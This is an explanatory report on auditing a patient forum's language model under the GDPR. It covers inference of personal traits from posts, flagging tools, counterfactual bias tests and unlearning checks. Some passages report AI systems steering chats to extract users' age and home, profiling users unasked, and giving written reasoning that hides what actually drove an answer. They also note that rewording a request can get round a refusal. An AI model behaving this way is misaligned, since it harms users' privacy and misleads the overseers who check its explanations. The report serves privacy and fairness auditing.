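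To check for memorisation, the researchers gave most of the models the beginnings of 720 long comments. The close matches were widely copied text, such as web links and well-known jokes. The models were therefore probably not reciting the comments, but this doesn't prove that training on these users' posts had no effect on the guesses. Testing that would require a comparison with a model trained without those posts.

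### Synthetic authors, real authors and short posts

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private, so later researchers have often used SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments by 300 invented people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced it. Khan, He and colleagues tested three inference methods on SynthPAI with GPT-4o in *GraphProfiler* (2026), and all three were right 87% to 89% of the time. But *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that SynthPAI's invented users write fewer and shorter posts than real Reddit users. *AccretionLink* (2026) adds that patterns left by the text generator limit how far the results apply to human writing.

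Khan and colleagues therefore also tested 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in the labels beside their usernames. After the researchers removed direct statements of age or sex from the comments, the method from the 2023 experiment was still right 92.1% of the time. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

These users had written hundreds of comments each on average. Single posts reveal much less. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about themselves. Anthropic's Claude guessed the writer's race correctly for 79% of the posts it answered, but 79% of the writers were white. It recognised 96% of the white writers and 17% of the Black ones. Claude did clearly better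 than always naming the most common answer on only two of nine traits, gender (69% against 54%) and political ideology (35% against 31%).

Some traits are hard to infer even from longer texts. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek rated how outgoing people were, but their ratings had almost no correlation with those people's own answers.

Most of these experiments used older models. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.2 on users' conversations. The model's inferences scored high in 80% of cases for interests, 67% for current residence and 45% for family composition. Newer models are probably better at spotting clues, so the forum should test with the strongest model that a curious employer could rent.

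### Chat histories and assistant memory

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post in public. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers filtered out messages in which users described themselves directly, then asked the open model Llama 3.3 70B to guess each user's age, gender and country, which the users had also reported. The table uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect guesses.

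| Trait | Always naming the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Country was easy to infer for some users, since most Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. The model recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated technical questions as evidence that the user was male or lived in the West.

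An assistant with a memory feature makes such inferences easier because it condenses months of conversation into a short profile. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 users up to February 2026. The users had asked for fewer than 5% of them. The paper classifies 41% of the entries as health disclosures, but most of those were details such as age or occupation, and only about 4% of all entries described symptoms or stigmatised conditions. More worryingly, it finds that the memory can record a passing complaint as a lasting trait, for example by turning a question about a cough into a note that the user has a persistent cough.

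Such a profile can leak without anyone asking for it. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether assistants reveal a sensitive trait through indirect clues when they write routine messages for a user. A chatbot can also draw personal information out of a user. In simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 steer small talk towards a user's home, age and sex, and it then guessed 59% of these correctly. The forum can avoid much of this by giving its chatbot no memory between conversations, or by letting members approve each entry.

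### Two legal situations

Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, a correct guess about someone does not always prove that the model contains that person's data, though people often assume it does. It depends on where the guess came from.

If the model guessed a fact about the writer by combining general patterns with the text in the prompt, the guess is not evidence against the model's anonymity. A model that has learned that nurses complain about night shifts doesn't contain Anna's data just because it can guess her job from such a complaint.

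Whoever runs that query is still processing personal data. An employer who pastes an applicant's posts into a model and asks about her health becomes a controller and needs a legal basis. The query is probably also profiling, because it evaluates a person, and Article 22 may apply if an automated decision follows. The employer has these obligations even if the model guesses wrong, because the guess is still about the applicant.

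If the guess depends on the person's own training records, it may fail the No Inference criterion, and the forum may have to treat the model's weights as personal data, even if nobody outside the company ever queries the model for such a guess.

### Comparing models with and without a member's posts

The forum can tell the two situations apart using the 20 models it trained for the membership tests. About half of them were trained on Anna's old posts. The auditor gives all 20 the same new posts by Anna, about shift work and sun cream, and records the probability each model assigns to the true answer.

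| Question about Anna | Models trained without her posts | Models trained with her posts |
|---|---|---|
| Does she work in healthcare? | 71% (range 64–78%) | 72% (range 63–79%) |
| Does she have lupus? | 6% (range 3–9%) | 48% (range 31–66%) |
| Does she have lupus? (new posts left out of the prompt) | 2% (range 1–3%) | 2% (range 1–4%) |

Both groups of models guess her job equally well, so that guess comes from the new posts and general knowledge. The guess about lupus depends on the models having been trained on her data. In the last row, where the prompt leaves out the new posts, the models trained on her data reveal nothing, so a test with only direct questions would have missed the problem.

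With eight traits and 50,000 members, the auditor makes 400,000 such comparisons, and some large gaps will appear by chance. To estimate how many, the auditor can shuffle the records of which models were trained on which member's data and repeat the calculation. If 900 gaps exceed 30 percentage points with the true records and 60 do with the shuffled ones, training probably caused about 840 of the 900.

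When a guess rests on the supplied text, it helps to know which posts revealed the trait. Khan and colleagues had their system cite the posts behind each guess about the real Reddit users. These posts typically made up about 3% of a person's history. GPT-4o could recover the trait from the cited posts alone in 52% of cases, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A user who wants to hide her age may therefore need to delete or rewrite only a few posts, although other posts sometimes contain the same clue.

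### Inferred health and belief

An inference can be special-category data even if the text behind it looks harmless. The leading case is the Court of Justice's 2022 decision in *OT* (C-184/20). A Lithuanian law required an ethics authority to publish declarations of interests online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing this name counts as processing special-category data because it can indirectly reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*, the Court added that the prohibition on processing such data applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it.

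Read literally, these rulings could make almost any collection of personal writing special-category data, since a good enough model will find some clue to health or religion in it. Applying Article 9 only once a system states, stores or uses the inference would be more workable, but a controller can't count on a court agreeing. The question makes little difference for the forum's archive, because most of its posts mention health openly. It matters more for religion, ethnicity and sexuality, which members seldom mention and which a consent form about health data wouldn't cover.

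The forum's chatbot can infer a member's religion even though the forum never asks it to. Suppose a member asks how to space her tablets if she can't eat between dawn and sunset, and the chatbot answers with advice for Ramadan. The answer may well be useful, but it states an inference about her religion, and the forum's logs now contain it. After *Meta*, it is a weak defence that nobody requested the inference. The forum can instruct the chatbot to answer the timing question without naming a reason, keep such inferences out of any stored profile, and test whether the instruction works.

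*DAIQ* (2025) offers a suitable measure for that test. It counts how often a model assigns a demographic trait to a writer whose question contains no clue to that trait. The ideal rate is zero. The forum should add questions that do contain clues, like the one about dawn and sunset, and count how often the chatbot mentions the trait without being asked.

### Running an inference test

The test needs authors whose true traits the auditor knows. Suppose 400 forum members fill in a survey about themselves and let the auditor use their posts. Their consent has to cover the sensitive traits, and the auditor should run the model on the forum's own machines. The auditor can use synthetic authors to fill gaps, such as illnesses that no volunteer has, but should report their results in a separate table.

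The auditor removes direct statements of each trait from the text, then asks the model to guess the trait and give a confidence level. The model may answer "undetermined", so it doesn't have to guess when the text contains no evidence. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) allows this answer when testing what an assistant's accumulated memory reveals about a user.

Each result needs a baseline, which is the accuracy of always naming the commonest answer. The baseline should come from the forum and not from the national census, because patients who join a forum may be older and more often female than the population. A simple score then shows how much of the remaining gap the model closes:

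skill = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

| Trait | Baseline | Accuracy | Skill | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 68% | 84% | 50% | 2% |
| Age bracket | 31% | 52% | 30% | 3% |
| Religion | 74% | 75% | 4% | 61% |

The baseline and the accuracy cover only the people for whom the model gave an answer. On average, the model seems to infer almost nothing about writers' religion, but the auditor still has to count its confident, correct guesses because an average can hide them. The auditor should also report accuracy separately for women, older members and other groups, since the errors in Zaman and Garimella's study were concentrated in some of these groups.

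*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model gives 150 guesses a confidence of 90%, about 135 should be right. If only 111 are, staff who read its output will believe many false things about members. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models were miscalibrated when guessing writers' ages. Poor calibration offers members little protection, because an attacker with some labelled examples can learn that guesses given 90% confidence are right only 74% of the time.

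Refusals are the hardest result to interpret. In the 2023 experiment, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 10.7% depending on the model's provider. Many of the refusals behind the highest rate were for comments on topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. In the test by Pagan and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini gave no guess for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the trait. The auditor should count "undetermined" answers and refusals separately, because a model that gives no guess for lack of evidence may give one when provided with more posts.

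A high refusal rate shows that the forum's own chatbot seldom profiles people on request, but it does little to protect the members, because anyone who can read their posts can paste them into a different model. Rewording the request may also get around a refusal. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with an open-weight model that answers such questions, to estimate what a model can infer from the posts.

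## Auditing profiling and automated decisions about people

The forum also plans a second use for its model, which is to flag members who seem to be in danger or to be selling prescription medicines, so that staff can review them. Suppose the model gives each member a score between 0 and 1, updates it after every new post, and flags anyone who scores above 0.70. Staff can then contact the member, hide posts or suspend the account. The forum's figures in this section are invented.

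### Duties that apply even if staff decide

The tool carries out profiling as defined in Article 4(4) of the GDPR. The GDPR allows profiling but attaches duties to it, most of which apply no matter who makes the final decision.

| Provision | Duty | Check on the flagging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 6 and 9 | Have a legal basis, and an exception for health data | Does the forum's assessment cover flagging, or only the chatbot? |
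| Articles 13 and 14 | Tell people about the processing | Compare the privacy notice with everything the model receives |
| Article 15 | Give people their data on request | Ask for a test member's data and look for the score and past flags |
| Article 21 | Stop profiling a member who objects, unless there are compelling grounds to continue (where the legal basis is legitimate interest) | Object for a test member, write a suspicious post and look for a new score |
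| Article 22 | Make no significant decision by automated processing alone, unless an exception applies | Measure what staff add to the flag |
| Article 35(3)(a) | Complete a DPIA before any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions | Compare the date of the DPIA with the date of the first score |

Article 35(3)(a) covers evaluations "based on" automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on it. A forum whose staff carefully review every flag may therefore fall outside Article 22 but still need a DPIA.

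The checks start with an inventory of traits. The auditor takes the complete input for 200 members and lists what it contains, such as posts, nicknames, joining dates and earlier flags. The auditor then reads the model's output for traits it has added, such as "probably depressed". If the input includes earlier flags, a privacy notice that mentions only "post content" would be incomplete. Earlier flags can also make one mistake lead to another.

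### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had to decide whether a credit score could meet these conditions. The case is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency that produced the score.

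A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whether to sign a contract.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's decision on the loan counted, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

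Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, notes that the other conditions were more clearly met than the requirement that the score count as a decision. The ruling depends on how lenders actually behaved, and auditors can measure such behaviour.

If the forum bought its scores from an outside company that acted as a separate controller, *SCHUFA* would apply almost directly. With an in-house tool, the forum both generates the score and makes the final decision, so the Court's concern about a gap in protection between two companies matters less. The main question is then whether staff contribute anything to the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines require meaningful human involvement, not "a token review".

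The Court reads Article 22 as prohibiting solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, even if nobody complains. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. But if a decision is based on health data, Article 22(4) also requires either explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Few members of a patient forum who sell medicines would consent to a tool that suspends them for it. The forum therefore has a strong reason to ensure that its staff actually review suspensions rather than leave them to the tool.

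An automatic suspension may significantly affect someone even if it is temporary. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Some deactivations were temporary, but drivers lost their income from Uber during that time. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed such decisions first. Uber has appealed. The case didn't involve software that interprets text, and a forum account rarely provides an income. Still, a patient who loses access to the only people she knows with her illness could plausibly claim a significant effect.

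### Rulings and laws since *SCHUFA*

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four more cases brought against SCHUFA. It allowed the agency's appeals and sent the cases back to a court in Dresden. But according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the court's written reasons require SCHUFA to explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other if a score really determined the outcome. SCHUFA can't refuse by making only a general claim of trade secrecy.

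The rulings also make it easier to prove that a score was decisive. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a guest commentary, explains that if a company refuses a contract soon after receiving a score, courts may presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig criticises the rulings for letting people demand the deeper explanation only after a score has harmed them. Earlier access could have helped them correct the score before it did harm.

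The criticism is fair about access requests, but Articles 13 and 14 separately require a controller that makes automated decisions to explain the logic involved even without a request. The forum should expect both kinds of question. If suspensions in its logs typically follow flags within a minute, a court could easily infer that the flags determined the suspensions, although the German presumption comes from credit cases and may not apply elsewhere.

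Germany also has a new rule on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by the German data protection authorities, says that the rule only creates an exception to Article 22, so a company that scores people still needs a legal basis under Article 6. If the company relies on legitimate interest, it should consider the new section's lists of criteria when balancing interests, even if a human makes the final decision.

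Rijo reports that the UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now allows significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve special-category data. That exception would matter to a British patient forum. California's rules on automated decision-making technology will apply from January 2027. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus may still change Article 22.

### How many flags are correct

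Suppose 500 of the forum's 50,000 members need review. The tool has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the members who need review, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

500 × 0.80 = 400 correct flags

49,500 × 0.05 = 2,475 false flags

400 ÷ (400 + 2,475) ≈ 14%

About 86% of the flagged members therefore don't need review, even though both accuracy figures sound good. The tool also misses 100 members who do need review. At the same sensitivity, the tool would have to produce only 400 false flags for half its flags to be correct, which would require a specificity of about 99.2%.

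An auditor must also check whether a supplier's figures apply to posts or to people. Suppose the tool wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless posts, and its errors are independent. A member with 40 harmless posts then has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.998⁴⁰) of at least one false flag, and a member with 400 has about a 55% chance. The forum's most helpful members, who tend to post the most, would therefore be the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

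False flags are easy to count because staff look at them, but the people the tool misses are among 47,125 members whom nobody reviews. A random sample of 1,000 of these members would contain about two of the 100 missed. It would be better for auditors to sample heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably more common, include some members from every other score range, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Two trained people should judge each history without seeing its score, using a written definition of "needs review". Auditors should report results for danger and illegal sales separately, since a tool may detect one well and the other badly.

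The threshold is also a policy choice. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 might halve the false flags but double the number of people in danger whom the tool misses. For medicine sales, the forum may accept more missed cases to avoid accusing innocent patients. For suicide risk, it may accept more false flags, provided a flag leads to a kind message rather than a suspension. The auditor should ask who chose each threshold and what error rates they expected.

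### Whether staff really decide

The error rates show how often staff should disagree with the tool. If 14% of flags are correct, attentive reviewers should dismiss about 86%. Suppose the logs show that staff dismissed only 150 of the 2,875 flags and acted on the other 2,725. At most about 400 of those actions were justified, so the staff were mostly approving whatever the tool flagged.

A high dismissal rate is less conclusive. Reviewers who see six false flags for every correct one may start dismissing flags out of habit. If they dismiss 2,800 flags, they can act on at most 75 of the 400 correct ones. To check for this, the auditor can add invented accounts to the review queue, some that clearly need help and some that clearly don't.

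Review times help to interpret these figures. An average member's 40 posts total about 3,000 words, which take more than ten minutes to read. Reviewers don't need the whole history every time, but even one average post takes about 20 seconds. If the median review takes 11 seconds, most reviews are too short for the reviewer to have read the post properly. The auditor should also check that reviewers can see the surrounding thread, have the authority to reject a flag, and don't have to justify rejecting a flag when they can approve one with a single click.

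An experiment can directly measure how strongly staff rely on the flag. The auditor takes 200 old posting histories, marks a random half as flagged, and asks staff what they would do. Their answers have no effect on the members. Suppose staff would suspend 41 of the 100 members marked as flagged and 12 of the 100 others. Because the marks were random, the difference of 29 must come from the flag or from chance, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

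No court has set a numerical threshold for too much reliance on a score. In *SCHUFA*, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The forum's result in this experiment is less extreme, but it would still make it hard to claim that staff form their own view. One remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the score.

Staff review also doesn't help the 100 members who need it but whom the tool fails to flag. In practice, the model's low score decides their cases. *SCHUFA* doesn't settle whether a failure to offer help can be a decision under Article 22. The forum can reduce the problem by letting members report worrying posts.

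### What a flagged member can ask to know

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a controller has to explain when Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

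The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how those data led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the agency from giving an explanation.

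The forum therefore can't answer a flagged member by sending the model's 8 billion parameters, or by just saying that nobody knows how a neural network works. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, the forum might tell the member, "Your score rose above the limit because you mentioned unused prescription tablets and wrote that throwing them away was a shame. Without the second remark, we would not have flagged you."

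If a controller considers some of the information a trade secret, or would have to reveal other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The forum might reasonably want to hide its exact threshold from people who sell medicines. It should prepare one file for the member and a fuller one for the authority, and the auditor should check that the two don't contradict each other.

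A member who asks for her data should also get the score. In the Austrian case, the Court said that if the agency had failed to disclose the credit profile it sent to the phone company, the right of access covered that profile. It also confirmed that data a controller generates itself fall under Article 14, so the forum can't leave scores out of its notices just because members supplied the posts.

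### Changing one detail at a time

*Counterfactual testing* means changing one detail of the input and running the model again. The results give the forum material for an explanation like the one above, and can reveal unintended influences.

Suppose a member called Yusuf_71 writes, "Three boxes of pregabalin left since my doctor switched me. Shame to bin them." Pregabalin is a prescription medicine that some people misuse. Because a language model's answers can vary, the auditor runs each version 20 times and finds that the averages are accurate to within about 0.02.

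| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original post | 0.83 |
| "Three boxes" becomes "two boxes" | 0.82 |
| "Pregabalin" becomes "antacids" | 0.31 |
| "Shame to bin them" becomes "I'll take them back to the pharmacy" | 0.22 |
| "Yusuf_71" becomes "Peter_71" | 0.66 |

The medicine and the last sentence affect the score most, as they should. But changing the nickname from Yusuf to Peter also brings the score below 0.70, so the forum would have flagged Yusuf but not Peter. Recital 71 of the GDPR calls on controllers to prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin or religion, among other things.

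A different result on one post could be due to chance, so the auditor repeats the swap on 1,000 posts with a variety of names. Suppose the tool flags 58 posts only with a name like Yusuf and 21 only with a name like Peter. If the names made no systematic difference, the 79 changed results should split roughly evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

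Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this method to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had commercial and open models assess job applicants and varied the clues to the applicants' race and gender. Simple instructions to avoid bias worked in bare test prompts, as earlier studies had found, but failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

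An auditor should therefore test the forum's tool with the exact instructions it uses in practice and look for bias in both directions. Karvonen and Marks also found that models could pick up race or gender from details such as the college an applicant attended, so removing nicknames from the forum's input may not remove the information they carry.

Counterfactual tests have several weaknesses:

- If either of two details is enough to trigger a flag, changing one at a time has no effect, and both look harmless. The auditor has to change some details in pairs.
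- An edit can change more than intended. Rewriting a post in another dialect may also make it sound angrier or more formal, so speakers of that dialect should check the rewrites.
- Several different edits can bring the same score below the threshold. A controller could report the one that sounds most respectable and omit the nickname.
- A test reveals what changes the score, but not whether the score is right. A tool that reliably reacts to the word "pregabalin" may still accuse hundreds of patients who take it as prescribed.

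The auditor should also make edits that ought to have no effect, such as adding a comma. If these edits move scores across the threshold as often as substantive changes do, the tool is too unstable for anyone to explain its individual results.

### Why the model's own reasons aren't enough

The easiest way to produce an explanation is to prompt the model to explain why it flagged someone. The answer is usually fluent, but it is also generated text and may not describe what caused the score. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so a plausible but false reason does not meet this requirement.

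In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, using multiple-choice questions that contained hints to the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and an exam hint is very different from a patient's post. But Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in their hiring test, where the models' written reasoning gave no sign of their racial and gender biases.

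The forum can test its model's explanations by editing the posts. Suppose the auditor takes 300 flagged posts and removes the detail that the model gave as its reason for each flag. The score falls below the threshold in 171 cases (57%), compared with 36 cases (12%) when the auditor instead removes a different detail of similar length. The stated reasons are clearly related to the scores, but 129 posts would still have been flagged without them. Some of those posts probably contained two details that were each enough for a flag, while for the others the forum would be giving members a false explanation.

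A more reliable method is for the software to try a set of changes that staff have approved, find those that bring the score below 0.70, and base the explanation on those results. The forum should keep the model version, the instructions and the input for every flag, because without them nobody could check the explanation after the next update.

### Whether errors fall unevenly

The overall error rates can conceal large differences between groups. Suppose the auditor divides the same 50,000 members by how they write.

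| | Standard English | Dialect or English as a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Members who need review | 450 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 369 (82%) | 31 (62%) |
| Members who don't need review | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,800 (4%) | 675 (15%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17% | 4% |

The tool is almost four times as likely to wrongly flag members of the second group as members of the first, and it misses 38% of those in the second group who need review, compared with 18% in the first. About 1% of each group needs review, so different levels of need don't explain the gap. Lowering the threshold for the second group would catch more people in danger but produce even more false flags. The forum would do better to improve the model, or to stop using it for these members until the model improves.

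An auditor can learn less from such a table when the groups are small. With only 50 people who need review, the 95% interval for the 62% runs from roughly 48% to 74%. If only eight of the forum's Polish-speaking members needed review, the auditor couldn't estimate the tool's sensitivity for them precisely enough to be useful and would have to rely more on rewritten test posts.

The correct answers can be biased too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined datasets that developers use to train hate-speech filters. Models trained on these datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The bias was already in the human labels, and annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when made aware of its dialect. If the forum's reviewers misread a dialect in the same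 way as the model, their answers will match the model's and the error table won't show the mistake. At least some of the reviewers who set the correct answers should know the dialects and languages concerned.

Measuring bias also requires knowing which groups people belong to. The auditor can often tell what language a post is in without asking, but using a model to guess members' ethnicity or religion would create the sensitive profiles that the audit is supposed to control. It is safer to survey members who consent and to store their answers separately from the flagging system.

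### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI, including using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A tool that finds posts offering tablets for sale relies on what a member has done. If the forum instead flagged members because they resembled earlier sellers, it would come much closer to the banned use.

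The Act's heavier duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. These duties include risk management, logging, human oversight and checks on data quality. People affected by significant decisions can also ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision. Some systems in the Act's high-risk categories are exempt from these duties because they perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

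The forum's tool doesn't clearly belong to any listed category. That could change if the forum used it to decide which patients get emergency care first, because the list includes emergency triage. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when its rules for the listed high-risk uses would start to apply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An auditor should confirm the date in the consolidated text of the Act. The GDPR checks on the forum's tool are due now, regardless of that date.

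## Checking that access, objection, correction and erasure work

If a member of a hypothetical forum asks about her flagging score, staff can find it in a database and delete it, but they can't do the same with what the model learned from her posts. According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), people have rights over both the training data and any model that isn't anonymous. An auditor therefore has to check how requests are handled for the model's weights as well as for the stored data.

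### What a member can ask for

| Right | In the training data | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her posts, with any labels attached to them | Whether the model has memorised anything about her, with examples of output |
| Correction (Article 16) | A wrong label or fact put right | No more false statements about her |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Her posts deleted, including copies | Memorised data about her removed |
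| Objection (Article 21) | Her posts left out of future training | No further use of her data in the current model |

The member has to give reasons relating to her own situation when she objects, and the forum may refuse on compelling grounds. Erasure has exceptions too. But she can withdraw her explicit consent to training on her health data at any time, without giving a reason. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but it is hard to see which exception would then let the forum keep her health data in the weights.

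Each training step on a person's post slightly changes a huge number of weights, and later steps on other people's posts change the same weights again. So nobody can search the weights for the person's name, overwrite a wrong date or delete the part that came from that person. The CNIL mentions influence functions, which estimate how much a training text contributed to the parameters, but considers them a matter for research. An objection is easy to act on before training, but afterwards it raises the same problem as erasure.

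The EDPB notes in its scraping draft that, under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to gather extra information just to answer their requests. It must still handle a request if the person supplies that information. A developer with a scraped dataset might ask for the address of a web page, or for prompts that make the model output the person's data. The forum can't use this rule to turn away members with accounts. The sister whose miscarriage a member described has no account, but she can point to the thread.

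If the forum's tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may still have memorised data about her. The forum shouldn't tell her that it holds nothing about her, because the tests haven't shown that.

If the chatbot searches the archive before answering, it may be quoting a live post rather than drawing on the model itself. The auditor can check this by switching the search off and asking again. Data that come only from the search are easy to delete.

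### Five possible responses

| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the posts from the dataset | The next model won't learn from them | The current model, unchanged |
| Retrain | A new model that never saw the posts in fine-tuning | Old copies, and anything the original developer had scraped |
| Unlearn | Less recall, without a full training run | Possibly, information that someone can recover |
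| Filter the output | Fewer disclosures by the chatbot | Everything in the weights |
| Withdraw the model | An end to the forum's own use of it | Copies that other people hold |

Removing the posts from the training data is necessary in every case, because otherwise the next training run will use them again. Temporarily withdrawing the chatbot makes sense if it is disclosing someone's illness and a filter can't reliably stop it.

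Retraining here means starting again from the downloaded model. Training the forum's current model further on a cleaned file would leave the influence of the removed data in place. An auditor could easily miss this mistake if the training log records only the file and not the starting model.

### How approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning tries to reach the result of retraining by a shorter route. The developer collects a *forget set*, here the member's posts, and a *retain set* of text that the model should still handle well. The simplest unlearning method raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while continuing to train normally on the retain set. In symbols, it adjusts the weights to minimise

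error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set

where λ sets how hard the method pushes. If λ is too small, the model still knows the posts. If it is too large, the model may also lose what it knew about her illness, or start producing nonsense, since nothing in the formula limits how large the second error can grow. Later methods cap the push, or train the model to give a neutral answer in place of the old one.

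None of this guarantees that the information has been removed from the model. The method makes certain outputs unlikely, but the weights can still encode most of a fact that the model no longer produces.

### Testing a deletion claim

The auditor should compare the model with one retrained without the member's data. The retrained model will still guess some answers about the member correctly, so the target should not be zero correct answers. Suppose the auditor runs five tests for a member with 400 posts.

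| Test | Before | After unlearning | Retrained without her posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: passages with at least a 1% chance of appearing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrased questions about her, answered correctly | 44% | 17% | 6% |
| Membership: share of held-out members whose posts score lower than hers | 99.6% | 0.2% | 48% |
| The same questions after light further training | 45% | 38% | 7% |
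| Chatbot answers that nurses accept | 81% | 76% | 81% |

The second row shows that the model still answers questions about her correctly far more often than it would by guessing. A supplier who reported only the first row could claim complete success.

The membership row shows that unlearning overcorrected. The unlearned model predicts her posts less well than those of almost every member it never trained on, so anyone who can calculate the score could tell that the forum had treated her posts specially. For the fourth row, the auditor briefly trains all three models on posts that don't mention her. The models can't have learned her details from these posts, so the jump from 17% to 38% means that the unlearned model had retained those details.

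A forum that has trained the reference model can use that model instead of unlearning, so the comparison is mainly useful for validating an unlearning method on a few test cases before applying it to many requests. The forum's 20 test models already include some that never trained on this member's own posts, and these can serve as a rough reference.

One member's results also depend partly on chance. To test the deletion procedure as a whole, the auditor can add 40 invented members to a test copy of the training file, train a model on it, and then request deletion for 20 of them chosen at random. If the procedure works, those 20 should look like invented members the auditor never added, and the other 20 should be as easy to detect as before.

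### When "forgotten" text came back

Published evaluations give good reason to run more than the first test. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, tested eight methods on 7-billion-parameter models that had learned news articles or Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced word-for-word recall and correct answers about the content to varying degrees, but only one avoided serious leakage in the membership test, which used a retrained model as its reference.

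*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that unlearned text can return without any attack. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values so that it needs less memory, and people routinely use it to run models on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods that also try to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.314 to 0.318, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3.

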